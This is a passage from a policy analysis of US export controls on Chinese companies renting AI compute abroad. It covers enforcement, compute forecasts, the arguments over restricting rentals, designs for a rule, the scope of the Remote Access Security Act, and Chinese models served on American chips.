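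A more immediate risk is that chips already in the region will be smuggled into China. Operators that lose their Chinese tenants and can't find new ones will want to sell, and the best offers may come from buyers who plan to take the chips to China. Moving a fifth of the 1 million H100e to China would add 200,000 to its domestic stock. These chips would then count as smuggled instead of rented in IFP's forecast, so the fall in renting would be larger than China's actual loss of compute.

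Chinese customers can still use data centers in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build one there and use it from abroad. Training an important model there would be risky, because the US government could inspect or shut down the site much more easily than one in Malaysia. Congress could also block this access by passing RASA. Still, a company that has just lost a cluster in Johor might find even a few months of computing in Virginia useful.

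### How strictly will the US enforce the rule?

BIS had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2027, according to 정, but the increase to 65 depends on Congress approving the budget. Even 65 people can't regularly check every large data center that might have a Chinese tenant, so the rule relies heavily on companies checking one another. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns their customers, and an exporter that ignores obvious signs of a Chinese tenant can be liable.

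BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures that could include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status under US export controls. Malaysia or Thailand could lose far more from these measures than from a few canceled leases, so their governments have a reason to help prevent evasion. But the US government may hesitate to punish a country whose data centers also serve American companies.

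Congress is likely to push for strict enforcement. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight, and Huang and Nvidia's general counsel have agreed to appear before three House committees. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation and write that "the status quo is not coming back", citing the reactions of suppliers and lenders as well as the government. The lenders' reaction may be the hardest to reverse, because a bank that has seen a rule change threaten a five-year lease will probably charge more to finance the next one, or refuse to.

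Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a "muddled path", in which fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House keep the United States from fully committing to strict controls or to a deal. For two more extreme scenarios, it gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute that Chinese companies can use anywhere. If Trump allows renting through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. If the government restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the ratio in 2027 is 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. By 2030 it could be between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending on how quickly China expands its chip production.

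IFP's October figures give a similar result for strict enforcement in 2027. If renting fell to zero and no more US-designed chips entered China that year, China would end 2027 with 4.6 million H100e instead of the forecast 8.8 million, about as much as it had at the start of the year. This would nearly double the US lead. More than half of the 4.2 million H100e lost would be rented compute, and the rest would be chips that IFP expected to enter China by smuggling or legal sale.

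## What are the arguments for and against restricting rented compute?

Supporters of restriction, including IFP, argue that renting gives Chinese companies much of what the US government tries to deny them by controlling chip sales. IFP's December report again recommends tighter controls but doesn't include a full cost-benefit analysis, so most of the discussion of drawbacks comes from other writers.

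Tan's main argument for restriction is that developers can train models on chips they don't own, so it is inconsistent to block the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. Tan adds that autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions need chips on site, but that rented compute is enough to train frontier models or analyze intelligence. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of RASA, makes the same case. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) warned that Chinese firms might commonly turn to overseas clouds if the gap between foreign chips and those available in China grew. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* now describes the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

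The military argument for restrictions is less direct, because it depends mostly on what the Chinese state could do with models trained by consumer internet companies. Two such companies, Tencent and ByteDance, hold the largest known leases. But Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries.

Some skeptics doubt that individual renters have enough chips to matter. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tan is right about the largest American models, but some competitive models take less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. INF Tech's chips, equivalent to about 5,750 H100e, could perform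 that many in about three weeks at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Tencent's lease from Oracle covers at least 17 times as much computing capacity as INF Tech used.

Views on how urgent it is to restrict rented compute depend on expectations about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute before models can build their successors without human help. They also argue that the country can risk slowing its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. If Anthropic is right, denying China compute in 2027 matters far more than denying it the same amount in 2032. A delay of several months matters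 less if Huang is right, and the United States then has more reason to protect its sales. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells chips to the operators those developers rent from.

### Does renting preserve American leverage?

Rented chips stay outside China, so the US government can cut off access to them later, which it can't do with chips that an American company has sold. Suppose a Chinese company gets 100,000 chips that last five years. Buying them gives it 500,000 chip-years of computing, but renting them gives it only 100,000 if the US cuts off access after a year. Tan describes the option to cut off access as a reason to hold back. A cutoff could quickly slow China's AI if it became more threatening, but the government could do this only once, and an early cutoff would use up that leverage for a small gain.

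However, a cutoff can't undo work customers have already finished. In a year, 10,000 rented H100s could train about 40 models the size of the earlier 100-billion-parameter example, and the customer would keep them all. The leverage therefore applies only to future models, and its value falls as Chinese developers' existing models become good enough for more purposes.

Supporters of restriction also think that unrestricted renting weakens the leverage the US gets from controlling chip exports, which it used in negotiating the 2025 truce over rare earths. A Chinese company that can rent B300s in Malaysia has less need for a licensed H200. According to Tan, closing the rental route would make chip licenses more valuable in negotiations, especially for chips slightly better than China's own. Tan adds that a law such as RASA could provide leverage even if BIS never used it, because the threat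 might be enough.

The November rule may show whether the US can use this leverage only once. BIS can grant licenses and later refuse new ones, so it could restore and remove access several times. But each reversal would give Chinese companies another reason not to depend on rented American chips, which would make the next threat less effective.

Renting may also help US intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suggests this might let them see what Chinese developers are doing. This power would help little when the provider is a neocloud such as Aolani, so this is a stronger argument for letting Chinese companies rent from American providers under license than for the unregulated market that existed before November.

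### Would restriction speed up China's chip industry?

Huang argues that tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on US compute. Nvidia similarly argues that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. This is a strong argument against restriction only if Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia if the US let them, and if losing access would lead to many more Chinese chips.

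Neither seems likely in the next year or two. Beijing is already steering Chinese companies toward domestic chips, as its response to H200 sales showed. Chinese chipmakers also have enough customers. Feith noted in June 2026 congressional testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their AI ambitions. More customers wouldn't quickly relieve the memory shortage that limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

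Huang's argument is more convincing over a longer period. A company like Moonshot would have little reason to work on the software problems of Chinese chips if it could rent Blackwells. Once it has to train on Ascends, its engineers will find solutions that other Chinese developers can also use.

Rhodium Group's two scenarios, introduced earlier, help to show how much this could matter. The table gives the US lead in compute in 2030 if Chinese companies can rent through large American cloud companies (the transactional approach) and if the government strictly enforces tighter controls:

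| China's chip production | Transactional approach | Robust enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is right that enforcement would make Chinese production grow quickly instead of slowly, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 on Rhodium's numbers, about the same as under the transactional approach with slow Chinese growth. But under enforcement the US would have given up several years of revenue, and China would have a larger chip industry that could keep growing after 2030. The table also doesn't show the effect of renting alone, because the enforcement scenario includes smuggling and H200 sales.

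Rhodium Group thinks that for either approach to be coherent, including the transactional one, the US must first stop smuggling and unregulated renting. Chinese companies would have little reason to accept conditions from an American cloud company if a neocloud offered the same chips without them. Its two scenarios therefore differ mainly over whether the US should offer a supervised alternative.

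*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. This fits reasonably well with Rhodium's figures, in which the lead in 2030 depends heavily on how fast Chinese factories improve, even with robust enforcement.

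Restriction could also push data centers in other countries toward Chinese chips. Tan explains that providers would have to do most of the customer checks, which would raise their costs and reduce their revenue, and that some foreign operators might find Chinese chips more convenient. This matters in Southeast Asia because analysts expect its market for leased data center space to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. China has few chips to export now, so a shift to Chinese chips is mainly a future risk. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues that the US should export compute, but not to China. That would keep foreign operators on American chips, but they would still have to check their customers.

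### How much revenue would restriction cost?

Tencent's lease from Oracle, at about $14,000 per chip per year, provides a rough estimate of the rent operators could lose. That price is $14,000 per H100e if the chips are H100s and $5,600 if they are B300s. Under IFP's original forecast, Chinese companies would have rented an average of 1.9 million H100e during 2027. At Tencent's prices, they would have paid $11 billion to $27 billion that year. Operators would lose all of this only if they couldn't find other tenants.

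Some supporters of restriction would welcome other tenants replacing Chinese ones, because they think Chinese demand takes scarce chips away from American customers. This reasoning, which the US government already applies to H200 sales, could apply equally to renting. An American startup can't use a Blackwell chip that ByteDance is renting in Malaysia, and Nvidia could have sold that chip to an American data center instead.

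The arguments about scarcity and lost revenue can't both be fully right. If chips are scarce, operators can quickly replace their Chinese tenants and will lose little revenue. If operators can't replace them, those tenants weren't keeping many chips from anyone else. The fall in Asian rental prices in late November suggests that operators there do lose revenue in the short run. But over several years, operators and Nvidia can send more of their new chips to places with other customers. Chinese tenants may also have increased the supply available to everyone, because their long leases helped operators borrow money to build.

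In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum expects RASA and a related bill to limit American AI development as well as China's. Lower revenue and higher compliance costs could have that effect, but it would probably be small for the biggest American cloud companies, which have plenty of other demand.

### How have other governments responded?

A lease between a Malaysian operator and a Beijing company can take place entirely outside the United States, but the US claims power over it because the chips are American. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses the US of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that it applies its laws to conduct abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson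 accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and called for the two governments to resolve their differences through consultation.

China can also retaliate. Tan notes that it controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defense industry depends. Restricting rented compute could give the US some advantage in AI but lead China to restrict other supplies the US needs, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

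The Southeast Asian governments have been much milder in public. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information and its trade ministry said they were studying the November rule (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A government spokesperson said Singapore doesn't condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). She is asking for better terms without disputing Washington's right to set them.

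Malaysia has said that its data centers must comply with US AI chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector's growth. Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) suggests the US crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

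These governments may be cooperating because they still need American chips, and that need may shrink. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes Washington for assuming that governments will readily give up sovereignty for US-controlled technology. If China had plenty of good chips to export, Malaysia could refuse American conditions much more easily. So far, the replies from Singapore and Malaysia support Washington's assumption more than Rhodium's criticism, but they came within days of the rule, before either country knew how many licenses BIS would grant.

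### Four ways to write a rule

People who want the US to restrict renting can disagree about how. The designs below differ in what a provider has to know about its customers.

| Design | What the provider must know | What the rule would miss | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all renting by Chinese companies | The ultimate owner of every customer | Customers who hide their owners | Checks on even the smallest customers |
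| Licenses above a threshold | Customers' owners, and how much compute Chinese ones use in linked data centers | Small clusters at separate sites | Ownership checks and license applications |
| Customer checks with reporting | Each customer's identity, owner and usage | False identities; it would also block no one | The government receives customers' private information |
| Limits on large training runs | What customers are running, and for how long | Smaller runs, and work split among providers | Providers monitor customers' work |

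A ban on renting to Chinese companies would be the simplest rule to state but one of the hardest to enforce, because providers would have to find out who owned every customer, even one renting a single chip for an afternoon. Tan points out that customers can hide their owners behind anonymous shell companies and disguise their location with virtual private networks. Banning all foreign customers would remove the need to tell Chinese companies from others, but American providers would lose their entire foreign market. A ban could also apply only to chips that the US won't export, so that it wouldn't affect ordinary services such as video streaming and storage.

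According to Morrison Foerster, BIS applies the November rule's threshold to the total compute that a data center, or a group of linked data centers, provides to companies from China and the other listed countries, rather than to each customer separately. If a hundred Chinese startups each rented one server with eight H100s, they would together use 800 H100e, above the limit of about 750. A large operator therefore has to know who owns even its small customers. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute for customers from the listed countries from the rest. That would make compliance easier, but operators could no longer shift spare capacity freely between customers. The main advantage of a threshold is that an operator can comply without looking at what customers are running, unless one claims the exemption for recommender systems.

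Customer checks with reporting would require compute providers to verify who their customers are, as banks must, and report to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed such a scheme for cloud companies so that the US government could notice sudden advances in AI and write more targeted export controls. CNAS (2026) thinks that providers probably already know something about their largest customers, but that this informal knowledge is no substitute for verification and reporting. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed such checks.

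Reporting alone wouldn't reduce the compute that Chinese companies rent, but it would show how much they rent, which is why ChinaTalk supports it even if the government doesn't block anyone. Reports from a dozen large providers could narrow the wide range of ChinaTalk's estimate more than any further study of press coverage. However, the government would also receive confidential information about many customers who had done nothing wrong, and its staff would have to review it. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that RASA would also require providers to investigate customers more thoroughly and keep records of individual transactions.

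Limiting only large training runs would disrupt the least business, since Chinese companies could still rent chips to serve users. A provider can use the number of chips and the hours of use to calculate the largest training run a customer could have completed, but it would have to monitor the chips more closely to find out whether the customer was training a model. Tan says providers have the technical ability to monitor customers' work but generally don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. Even close monitoring might not show whether a customer is training a model, because in some kinds of training the model spends most of its time writing answers for a program to score, which looks much like ordinary use.

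Choosing the limit would also be hard. The AI Diffusion rule's control on model weights applied above 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. A limit low enough to cover that model would apply to almost any two-week training run on 10,000 H100s. A developer could also use one provider for the main training run and another for later stages, so that neither saw the total.

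Any rule that treats Chinese companies differently depends on customer checks, so the more important choice is what happens after a provider identifies a customer. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, audits when any renter exceeds a certain amount of compute, and license reviews only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. This would focus BIS's limited staff on the largest cases. But K2 Thinking needed so little compute that the threshold for license reviews would have to be a few thousand chips rather than a hundred thousand.

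### Which services count as renting?

A rule also has to define which services it covers. The Senate version of RASA covers only infrastructure services, in which a customer rents the machines and installs its own software. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS argues that this is too narrow, because a customer could also train a model on a platform service, where the provider manages the machines and the training software. IAPS recommends covering platform services too, but keeping the Senate bill's limit to items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive goods and technology, so that BIS wouldn't gain power over ordinary software.

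The House version appears to go further by covering finished software that people use over the internet. Because that includes chatbots, BIS could use the bill to restrict foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. The Commerce Secretary has already tried something similar under other powers, telling Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut off access, but IAPS says it is unclear whether current law lets the government control remote use of a model. IAPS doesn't think Congress has to leave such software out of the bill. It suggests Congress could use the bill to state what BIS may and may not control, so that officials rely less on powers written for other purposes.

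### Do US-chip data centers help Chinese models spread?

Restricting what Chinese companies can rent doesn't stop other companies from running Chinese models on American chips. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, support the November rule but see a contradiction in US policy. The Trump administration wants the world to use both American chips and American models, yet exporting the chips makes it easier for people abroad to use Chinese models.

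This is possible because many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. A company such as Together AI or Fireworks can download them, run the models on American chips and charge customers to use them. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps companies run several Chinese models on its hardware. China has too few chips of its own to support this spread. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that wider use of the models increases China's influence abroad and earns money for their developers.

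A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips can therefore still reach foreign users, as long as it publishes the model and other companies want to run it. The rule mainly hurts such a developer's ability to train models. It would do more harm to a developer that keeps its best model private and has to serve every user itself, and it could encourage more Chinese developers to publish their models.

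Restricting who can serve Chinese models would be much harder than restricting who can rent chips. Every provider would have to check which model each customer was running, including versions that the customer had renamed or retrained. American companies would lose business, and anyone with enough chips could still download the model and run it privately. China also benefits less when an American provider serves its models than when Chinese companies rent the chips themselves. The American provider decides what to run and keeps the customer relationship, and if the model's license allows free commercial use, the provider may owe the developer nothing. American developers can also compete for these users by offering better or cheaper models, without any new export control.
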